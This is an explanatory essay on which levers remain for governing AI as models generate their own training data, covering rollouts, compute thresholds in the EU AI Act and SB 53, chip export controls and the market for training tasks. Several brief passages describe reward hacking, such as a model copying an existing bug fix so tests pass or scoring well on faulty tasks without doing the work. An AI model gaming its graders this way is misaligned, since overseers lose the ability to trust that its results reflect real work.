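# Governing AI when models generate their own training data: which levers remain

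## What control over training data offered, and what is replacing it

For most of their short history, large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learned from text that people had written, such as web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. Developers now use the models themselves to produce a growing share of the training data. A model writes text for another model to learn from, or attempts thousands of programming problems that a computer can check, and the developer trains on the results.

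This matters for AI governance, the laws, standards and institutions through which governments and others try to steer the technology. Governance needs levers, which are things an overseer can observe, restrict or attach conditions to in order to influence how companies develop or use AI. Training data was one possible lever, but its usefulness depended on developers having to get it from somebody else.

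### How a model learns

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. The resulting base model has picked up a great deal of language and knowledge but has little practice at carrying out instructions. Researchers found that prediction error falls at a fairly regular rate as developers add computing power and data together, and that adding only one brings diminishing returns (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Developers racing to build bigger models therefore also competed for text.

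Reinforcement learning comes later. The model tries something, receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability come increasingly from this and other work done after pretraining. The form that matters most here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer can check the result automatically.

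Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe an environment as the simulated setting in which the model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task combines an instruction with a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores the model's attempt. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

Suppose a repository holds a calendar library that rejects 29 February in leap years. The prompt is an instruction to make the failing tests pass. In the environment, the model has a copy of the repository and can open files, edit them and run commands. In one rollout, the model reads the code, changes a line, runs the tests, changes another line and stops. The grader then runs the whole test suite and records 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.

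The developer repeats the task many times, because the model's choices contain some randomness and the attempts differ. The Chinese company DeepSeek used groups of 64 attempts to train its reasoning model R1, according to Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. Say that three of the 64 pass. A common method then compares each rollout with its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

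The average here is 3/64, or about 0.05, and the standard deviation is about 0.21. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +4.5 and each failing one about −0.2. Training then updates the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in the three passing rollouts more probable and the steps in the others slightly less probable. If all 64 attempts had passed, or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time.

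The grader has to be sound as well. A model might find a later version of the repository that already contains the bug fix, and copy the fix. The tests would pass, and training would reinforce the copying.

The 64 transcripts are synthetic data, training data made by a model or program rather than by people. Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in expensive tasks, expects rollouts to reach about half a million tokens each. At that length, one short bug report would yield 32 million tokens of training text for about $480 in computing.

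Self-play and distillation are two variations on this example. In self-play, a system learns from games against itself or from problems it sets itself. In the example, the model would plant the bug, write the tests and fix the bug. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher, which can be the developer's own model or a competitor's. In the example, the developer might train a smaller model to imitate the three successful rollouts.

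### Data as a barrier and as a checkpoint

A firm with exclusive licences, a private archive or years of user records had an advantage because it could train on material its rivals lacked. This advantage was limited in pretraining, because so much of the text was free. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied about 80% of the tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, and more than 60% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 relied on it, according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*. Will DePue of OpenAI, in *A Stargate for Data* (2026), says this is the main reason leading models have felt so alike. He expects the advantage to grow as companies move on to private collections that their competitors cannot buy.

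Training data also gave outsiders some oversight, because the text came from outside the firm. Researchers could inspect a public archive, and a publisher could refuse access to its pages or charge for it. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) reported that by mid-2024 OpenAI and Google were racing to secure sources of text, and to pay for some of them. The buying has continued. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026), a Chinese report on AI companies stocking up on used books, describes single orders of between 1,000 and a million volumes.

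Governments made little use of control over training data before synthetic data began to weaken it. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, observe that academic and regulatory work on data had mostly concerned privacy, copyright and discrimination, and had neglected data as a means of governing what advanced models can do. Developers also disclose less than they did. HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers grade AI developers on disclosure, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque categories.

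### When human text runs out

Developers turned to synthetic data partly because the supply of human text is finite. The standard estimate, from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), is that the effective stock of public human text is around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues began with the size of Google's index, roughly 250 billion pages, and multiplied it by the average amount of text on a page to get a raw figure of 510 trillion tokens. They then reduced this figure because they judged that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text can be used for training without a significant loss of performance. They also adjusted it upward, by a factor of up to five, because developers can train on the same text more than once. They based this second adjustment on experiments by Muennighoff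 and colleagues, who found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as useful as training on new text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts that beyond four passes the gains shrink quickly and new data is worth more.

The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring them to about 330 trillion, so the median forecast is that training sets will match the whole stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

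Epoch AI's latest revision, *AI in 2030* (2025), barely changes the date when public human text is expected to run out. It projects that training sets will grow 2.7-fold a year and use up that text before 2030 if trends hold. But Epoch AI now expects data in general to last until 2030, because images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold or more and synthetic data could add to it further. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still puts the date between 2026 and 2032, according to The Living Library, and cautions that synthetic data has not yet proved a full substitute in pretraining.

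These dates mark when training sets would equal the stock of public text, not when models would stop improving. *Rethinking AI data from scraping to sustainable and ethical data sharing* points out that organisations also hold more data in private databases than the open web contains. The shortage is uneven across languages. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, and Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. However, in early 2025 Caputo cited reports of disappointing pretraining runs at companies whose models seemed to use around 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. Either good text is much scarcer than that estimate suggests, or something other than data caused the disappointing results.

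### Less human data, less of other people's data, or none from outside

The statement that models now generate their own training data can carry three different claims, and people often run them together.

The mildest claim is that models need less human data. In reinforcement learning, the evidence for this is good. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek, in training R1, turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written, checkable problems into trillions of tokens of rollouts. But R1 started from a base model that had already learned from a vast body of human text. Some fresh human text may also be necessary to prevent model collapse, the degradation that can occur when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reports research suggesting that even tiny amounts of real human data may be enough, but this doesn't show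 that models can do without it.

A separate claim is that developers need less data belonging to others. This is different from needing less human data. A company that pays its own staff to write tasks uses plenty of human data and owns all of it, while one that distils a competitor's model may use hardly any new human data yet depends completely on an outsider. So far, developers are still buying. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for most tasks, with exclusive deals costing four to five times as much as shared ones. DePue puts total spending with data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year and says that hard tasks for reinforcement learning are running short. DePue works for a buyer and many of Barber and Denain's interviewees are sellers, so they all have reason to think highly of data. Still, companies would be unlikely to spend this much if their models could already supply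 the same thing. The shift so far is towards in-house production. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers were building substantially more of their environments themselves.

The strongest claim is that developers need no outside data. That would require a system that sets its own problems and checks its own answers without first learning from human text. Game-playing programs are the usual precedent, but whether language models can do the same is disputed.

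These differences affect what an overseer can do. If models merely need less human data, its owners can still withhold or charge for what is needed, which may be the data that matters most. If developers own all the data they need, no supplier can refuse them, though a government could still demand disclosure. The strongest claim, if true, would end both of the roles data used to play.

### Four tests of a lever

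Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why governments can feasibly control computing hardware, and the same four serve as tests for any other lever:

- Can an overseer see it?
- Can someone withhold it from a particular user?
- Can anyone measure it?
- Are its suppliers few?

Advanced AI chips do well on all four tests. A large cluster needs a data centre drawing dozens of megawatts, its owner can disconnect a customer, engineers can count the chips and rate their speed, and a single company manufactures most of the best ones. The tests cover only whether control is feasible, and an input could pass all four without being worth controlling. Sastry and colleagues argue separately that computing power strongly affects what AI systems can do.

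Ordinary datasets are hard to control. They fit on hard drives, which anyone can hide or carry across a border. Withholding datasets is even harder than finding them, because once someone has published a file, others can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove those copies. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem." Anyone holding a dataset can count its tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues note that researchers have no accepted measure of quality, which is a large part of what makes data useful. The supply of data is also spread across the web's millions of authors. Common Crawl gathered much of their output in one place, but this gave nobody control because every user could keep a copy.

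Synthetic data does worse on the first two tests. Web text has to pass from its producers to the developer, and each handover gives outsiders a chance to inspect it. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, point out that these handovers disappear when one company generates the data, processes it and trains on it. Hausenloy and colleagues, who want governments to use data as a lever, concede that developers could do all of this covertly.

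### Six positions and the facts that divide them

People disagree about what should replace the old control over training data. Some favour controlling computing power, because generating millions of rollouts takes chips even when it takes no outside text. Others argue that data can still be controlled at new points, including the vendors who build environments and the companies whose models serve as teachers. A third group would act through researchers, because relatively few people know how to make this kind of training work. A fourth emphasises evaluation access, meaning what outside testers may see and do with a model and its training records, because a test can reveal dangerous abilities whatever the model learned from. A fifth would leave development alone and set conditions on release and use. A sixth expects all these controls to fail before long and wants societies to prepare to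 withstand widely available, capable AI.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. If language models can learn through self-play instead of from human data, new controls on data lose most of their effect, so it matters what game-playing systems achieved without human examples and how far reasoning models have repeated it. The argument for controlling computing power depends on chips staying scarce and large training efforts staying visible. Epoch AI casts doubt on this by noting that developers can generate synthetic data at several sites more easily than they can pretrain a model across them. The last dispute is about whether rivals can reproduce a leading model's abilities by collecting its outputs. If they can, any restriction on the company that built the model delays them only for as long as the copying takes.

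## The case for computing power as the remaining lever

The argument for governing AI through computing power, or compute, starts from the fact that models need chips to generate training data. When developers trained mainly on web text, a group with few chips could still hold an enormous archive. When models generate the data, a government that limits how many chips a developer has also limits how much data the developer can make, as well as how much it can train on.

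Synthetic data also makes chips more useful. A developer that uses chips to generate training text may avoid the diminishing returns of adding chips without more data, though how far depends on how well reinforcement learning scales. On this view, governments lose little control when developers produce their own data, because control over chips also gives control over the data made with them.

The argument holds better for rollouts than for tasks. At the computing price that Mechanize quoted, 64 rollouts of 50,000 tokens each cost about $48. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 or more per task, so a developer that buys a task at those prices pays more for it than for all 64 rollouts. Limiting chips would limit the whole supply of data only if models also wrote most of the tasks and graders.

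### Why chips are easier to control than data

Chips are easier to withhold than datasets because they are physical objects and can't be copied as data can. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and their co-authors, describes three ways governments could use this advantage. They could gain visibility, for example by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. They could influence who builds which systems and how fast, as export controls and publicly funded computing already do. They could also enforce rules through the hardware, for instance by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run before it can start. Governments and companies are trying out some of these ideas, but others still need basic research.

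Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds an incentive to comply. A government could let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight, and chip-exporting countries could sell only to countries that regulate their own developers. The proposal follows the international regime for nuclear material. Belfield notes that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the AI supply chain.

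Chips therefore still do very well on the test of having few suppliers. The other three tests are harder to pass when models make their own data. A large data centre is easy to see, but generating a rollout involves the same operations as answering a customer, so an inspector can't tell from the power consumption which it is doing. Belfield describes a proposed check in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A late reply suggests the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

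The computing used to train a particular model is similarly hard to measure. Anyone with access can count chips and hours, but working out how much of that computing went into the model takes the developer's records and an agreed rule about what to include. To withhold chips, a government has to block every route to them, including rental.

### What the thresholds count

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Lawmakers use computation as a stand-in for danger because a developer can estimate the computation in advance, while people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, as Belfield points out.

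The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train by Belfield's figures, so the leading developers passed this threshold years ago. The exact rule for counting compute matters mainly to companies some way behind them.

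Caputo objected in early 2025 that reasoning models gain much of their ability after pretraining, and that regulators would have to stretch the Act's wording, "cumulative" compute "used for training", quite far to cover the compute used at that stage. The European Commission (2025) adopted such a broad reading that July. Its guidelines generally require providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including computation used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. The Commission had good legal grounds, since the Act's recitals list synthetic data generation alongside pretraining and fine-tuning.

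The computation used to generate rejected data counts as well. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

The guidelines also list computation that providers may leave out. Providers need not count the generation of publicly available synthetic data, which may be indistinguishable from other public data. They may also omit evaluations, the training of reward models (models that score outputs during training), and failed data-generation experiments whose results they discard. A developer could have trouble deciding whether a batch of discarded rollouts was a failed experiment or the rejected part of a successful one. In distillation, the provider may leave out the computation used to train the teacher model.

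The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets a higher threshold of 10^26 operations, which includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data. Rollouts probably count, because reinforcement learning can't take place without them. It is less clear whether a developer must count the computing power used to generate one model's pretraining text with another model.

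| Computation | EU guidelines (10^25) | SB 53 (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Weight updates in reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private rollouts | Counts, including rejected ones | Probably counts |
| Generating private text for pretraining | Counts | Unclear |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Unclear |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned |

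A developer above California's threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are valuable because a company that generates its own training data may run a powerful model internally for months before releasing anything.

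Both laws are in force, but enforcement is recent. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order recalls, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

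New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Both states and California face pressure from the federal government. A draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, Roll Call reported in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Justice Department task force is also targeting California's laws, among others (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

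### A worked example

Suppose a developer gives a model one million tasks and collects 64 rollouts of 50,000 tokens for each, or 3.2 trillion tokens in total. The model uses 100 billion parameters to process each token. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter used, one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

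generation = 2 × 10^11 × 3.2 × 10^12 = 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP

training = 6 × 10^11 × 3.2 × 10^12 = 1.92 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU threshold. If the rollouts are ten times longer, the total rises tenfold to more than double the threshold, even though the developer has used the same million tasks and no new human data.

| Tokens per rollout | Generation | Training | Total | Over 10^25? | Over 10^25 without generation? |
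|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6.4 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 225,000 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 500,000 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

When the developer trains on every rollout, generation is always a quarter of the total. Leaving generation out changes the answer only for rollouts between about 195,000 and 260,000 tokens. The omission is only slightly bigger than the 30% error the European Commission allows in providers' estimates.

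Generation matters far more when the developer rejects most of what the model produces. Suppose the rollouts are a million tokens long and the developer trains on one in ten. Generation then takes 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and training only 3.8 × 10^24. Training alone is well under the EU threshold, but counting generation puts the run well over it. The Commission closed this large gap by deciding to include rejected samples.

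By the same arithmetic, a rival that copies a finished dataset saves a quarter of the computation if every rollout is used for training, and still needs chips for the rest. If only one rollout in ten is used, copying saves 77%, so controlling chips gives much weaker control over data.

The example has so far left out the base model's pretraining, which both laws count together with reinforcement learning. Pretraining a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens, about what leading models used in early 2025, would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding even the 50,000-token rollouts would bring the total to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold whether or not generation counts. Even with 500,000-token rollouts, the total would be only about a third of California's threshold of 10^26.

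The EU result may change if one company publishes the base model's weights and another does the reinforcement learning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. That threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP here, and the run with 50,000-token rollouts uses less. The second company would apparently have none of a provider's duties, even though training the finished model took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

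Distillation leaves a wider gap. If the 100-billion-parameter model writes the same 3.2 trillion tokens for a new 10-billion-parameter model, generation takes 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP as before, and training the new model takes 1.9 × 10^23. The total is less than a tenth of the EU threshold, and it would be the same if the larger model had taken 10^27 FLOP to train.

### Chip export controls

Thresholds make developers report and assess what they build but don't stop anyone from building it, which export controls are meant to do. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sellers need a licence to ship a controlled chip, and the rules also cover many chips made abroad because their makers rely on US technology.

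Chinese companies had other ways to get computing power, and the US government has spent 2026 trying to block them. On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, confirmed that sellers need a licence to sell to any buyer whose ultimate parent company is based in China, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month enforcement gap may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had existed.

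A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion. US-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if they meet reporting conditions.

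Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

The Commission's guidelines list the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second and assume that developers achieve half of that. At this rate, 760 chips would take about ten months to perform 10^25 FLOP, and more than eight years to perform 10^26. They could finish the example's run with 50,000-token rollouts in about eleven weeks. The limit thus allows modest reinforcement learning on an existing model, but not training on the scale of the leading developers.

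The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group that shares work and data as one. A developer might therefore rent less than the limit at each of several unlinked sites, generate rollouts at all of them and collect the files afterwards. The rule controls access to computing power, but rollouts can cross a border as files. It also abolishes the separate export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 as part of a worldwide licensing system that never took effect.

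Evidence on how well the controls work is mixed. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures appear in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is enough for very large training efforts if one developer could gather the chips, though Belfield expected the largest training run of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts. But SemiAnalysis also says that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the November rule, so the new restriction is already affecting who can rent computing power.

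### Customer checks by cloud providers

The restriction on rental works only if cloud providers know their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. In practice, a provider has to find out where a customer's ultimate parent company is based and add up the computing power it supplies to companies from the restricted countries, across linked sites if necessary. If the total would exceed the limit, the chips going into that data centre need a licence.

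These checks have to continue after the chips are installed. Morrison Foerster says the rule also covers changes of use, so a provider can't buy chips for European customers and later switch the chips to a Chinese customer without considering the limit again. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The agency is taking public comments until 19 January, and the law firm lists the limit and the method of adding up linked sites as issues companies could raise.

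The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees, but does not otherwise distinguish between kinds of model. The checks help keep chips from Chinese companies, but they don't give regulators a general view of everyone else's large training runs. An executive order by President Biden came closer to doing so by requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and on very large data centres. As Caputo recounts, President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

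### When more ability needs less computing

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds would have missed reasoning models, even though these were plainly among the most advanced. The broader rules for counting computation in the EU and California partly address this problem, but they don't help if a developer reaches the same ability with less total computation.

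Ball estimates that algorithms improve by around 400% a year and expects that, with cheaper computing as well, a given ability will cost about a tenth as much after twelve months. A fixed threshold would then miss more and more models with abilities that once required 10^25 FLOP. The EU can partly make up for this because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk by its own decision. California's law, however, defines a frontier model by computation alone.

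Ball would regulate companies instead of models, partly because developers now update their models' weights almost weekly and it is increasingly hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. SB 53 partly does this with its revenue test, but the test applies only to companies that have passed the compute threshold. A new company with an efficient method and a small budget would escape both tests.

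Better algorithms weaken export controls less than they weaken thresholds. A developer with more chips can use the same improvements, so rivals who are short of chips are still at a disadvantage. But the shortage doesn't keep those rivals below any particular level of ability, which is what a government needs if it is worried about a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons. Sastry and colleagues accept this limit and say that specialised models that need little computing but have dangerous abilities call for other policies.

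Belfield says that the case for compute governance assumes more computing power will continue to drive progress, and that it would be much weaker if scaling failed, algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training across many sites. Synthetic data supports the assumption about computing power, because it gives developers a use for more chips after they run short of human text. But it also makes training easier to spread out, because developers can generate rollouts in many places at once.

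## The case that data can still be controlled, at new points

A developer with enough chips to generate millions of rollouts still needs tasks for its model to attempt and graders that the model can't exploit. It may also need facts that no simulation contains, such as the results of laboratory experiments. People who still see data as a lever argue that the point of control has moved from web text to these scarcer inputs, and that governments could regulate them.

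### The data supply chain

Hausenloy and colleagues describe AI training data as moving along a supply chain. People and organisations produce it, aggregators such as Common Crawl collect it, and developers or contractors clean it. Developers then use it for pretraining and for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. An overseer could act wherever data changes hands. They survey about 15 ways of doing so and recommend five:

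- **Canary tokens.** Producers of hazardous documents would embed unique strings in them and register the strings with a regulator. Developers would have to scan their training data and drop any document containing one.
- **Filtering.** Developers would have to run automated filters that remove harmful content, using criteria from a government safety agency.
- **Reporting.** Developers of models above a certain threshold, and the vendors who supply them, would have to disclose their datasets to an auditor.
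- **Security.** Developers would have to guard their datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, as closely as they guard model weights.
- **Customer checks.** Data vendors would have to verify who their customers are and tell the government who is asking for certain datasets.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the scheme is weaker when a developer secretly generates its own data. They also point out that developers usually add safety training after pretraining, so an internal version of a model that hasn't yet had this training could write dangerous training data for its successor.

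Some of the five proposals handle this better than others. Canary tokens do little about rollouts, because the model writes new text in which the registered string would rarely reappear. Customer checks do nothing when no data is sold. Filtering and security still make sense, but the developer has to carry them out and an inspector has to be able to check the work. Reporting is least affected, since a government can order a company to describe its data wherever the data came from, but no supplier holds records that an auditor could use to check the report. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a possible remedy, proof of training data, which is a way to verify that a model learned from the dataset its developer declares, but they describe it as still emerging.

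### Can synthetic data be a lever itself?

In response to this problem, Thakur and Hausenloy argued in 2025 that synthetic data could itself become a lever. Developers could generate large numbers of malicious or deceptive inputs and train their models to withstand them. Developers could also generate extra examples where real data is sparse, as with financial transactions in rural areas. Finally, they could agree on a set of values with ethicists and other experts, generate text that reflects those values, and discard any that deviates.

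These are sensible practices for a developer, but they don't give anyone else control over the developer. The company chooses the attacks, the gaps and ultimately the values, and it also checks the results. Thakur and Hausenloy argue that companies have their own reasons to curate data carefully, because it improves the model's output and spares them embarrassment. Those reasons support good engineering, which a company might adopt without any overseer.

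A government could turn any of the three into a lever by making it compulsory and inspecting the result. Thakur and Hausenloy come closest to this when they recommend that developers thoroughly document how they generate synthetic data, so that others can judge whether a model is reliable. But the control would then come from the legal duty and the inspector's access.

### The market for tasks and graders

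Environments, tasks and graders are a more promising place to act, because developers still buy many of them from outsiders. The best public evidence on this trade is a study by Barber and Denain, who interviewed nine people and received written answers from nine more, at environment startups, leading AI developers and newer AI developers. Four others only reviewed the findings. Most of the figures come from anonymous sources in a secretive business, so they are a better guide to rough prices than to the size of the market.

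Most tasks cost developers $200 to $2,000, and the environments cost extra. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Developers also pay a high premium for exclusive deals, which suggests that they value keeping good tasks from their competitors. These costs and exclusive deals therefore restore some of the old barrier to entry.

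Quality is the main constraint on supply. Vendors told Barber and Denain that they could find experts fairly easily but struggled to manage them and check their work. Interviewees were most worried about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. One founder said preventing it takes many rounds of revision.

Mechanize, which sells tasks, argues that developers should pay for this work. It estimates that computing for a task costs $480 in a single training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task five times in research and production. At that total, saving a few hundred dollars on a bad task makes little sense. But these figures assume the half-million-token rollouts that Mechanize forecast. At the 100,000 tokens it considered typical in August 2025, computing would cost $96 a run and $480 over five.

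The supply is also concentrated. Lawfare cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. Mercor, one of the best-known vendors, has been growing fast. It bought the environment builder Deeptune in July (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026), and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026). Having few suppliers is one of Sastry and colleagues' four tests for a lever, and the US government could regulate most of the suppliers under its own law.

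These vendors already sell to the companies that US chip controls are meant to hold back. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Some of what they buy is environments, though nobody has published a separate figure for those. If DePue is right that developers worldwide spend roughly $7 billion a year with data vendors, the Chinese share would be about 7%. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win Chinese developers as clients.

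Customer checks would at least show the government what these vendors are selling and to whom. Cutting off the trade is a bigger step and might not work for long. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the boom in AI data companies, puts Chinese vendors only six months to a year behind American ones in raising money. One of them, UniPat, was less than a year old in September, when it was reportedly negotiating an investment of about $300 million led by Alibaba.

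According to Barber and Denain, developers are shifting to in-house production because they avoid paying a vendor's margin, can keep their training priorities secret and have their own experts in fields such as AI research. The secrecy is a particular problem for governance. A vendor's order book might reveal that a company had started to train its model on hacking or laboratory work, but there is no such order when the company's own staff write the tasks.

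### Free tasks and automatic ones

Anyone can now download hundreds of thousands of tasks for free. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026, describes about 365,000 from 23 open collections, in a common format that works with a single command. Roughly 198,000 are software engineering tasks, 137,600 involve searching for information, and 28,600 involve using a command line. At $200 each, the bottom of the usual price range, they would cost $73 million.

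Programs produced many of these tasks. SWE-smith, the largest collection, has more than 80,000 tasks, made by automatically inserting bugs into working software and keeping the tests that caught them. Terminal-Lego used language models to turn questions from a programming forum into about 13,800 tasks, and kept only those that passed an automatic check. Neither method needs a specialist to write each task.

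But many open tasks are faulty. Prime Intellect tested several collections by applying the known correct solution, which should pass, and by changing nothing, which should fail. Only 2,232 of 4,703 tasks in one collection passed both checks, and 6,275 of 32,079 in another. A model could have earned full marks on some of the rejected tasks without doing anything. Other collections lost hardly any tasks, and some of the losses came from broken but repairable software images. Still, these two collections lost about 28,000 tasks, and the headline total of 365,000 includes most of them.

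The checks also miss tests that reject correct solutions. A model may fix a bug correctly but differently from the original programmer, and fail a test that requires a particular error message. Training then penalizes the model for a valid fix. Human-checked tasks can be flawed too. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, after examining 138 of them and finding serious faults in 59.4%.

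Prime Intellect sells the infrastructure for training on these tasks, so it gains from a large free supply. It has also argued that leading developers' private environments make it harder for open projects to compete, according to The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*. Private environments can have this effect even when there is a large free supply, because the tasks differ. Free tasks are plentiful in programming and search, where a computer can check the answer, and they are good enough to be useful. Prime Intellect describes training an open model on one of the cleaned collections in two days on six servers. The expensive tasks that companies buy are longer, come from specialised kinds of work and have graders that people have revised many times.

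Vendors of training environments give governments some control over the hardest tasks, but probably only for a limited time. Vendors will matter much less if models learn to write hard tasks and reliable graders themselves, as the Absolute Zero Reasoner already tries to do for short programs. Much of the trade's growth is also in office work, such as filing expenses and updating customer records, which has little to do with the dangers that most worry governments. Customer checks might be more worthwhile if they covered only vendors of environments for sensitive work, such as breaking into computer systems.

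### Laboratory data that simulation can't supply

A program can test code in seconds, but finding out what a change to a living organism does usually requires an experiment. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) base their case for data controls on this difference. They argue that computing power and code are now widely available, while biological data takes money and expertise to produce. Restricting a small part of that data might therefore do more to prevent misuse than restricting the models.

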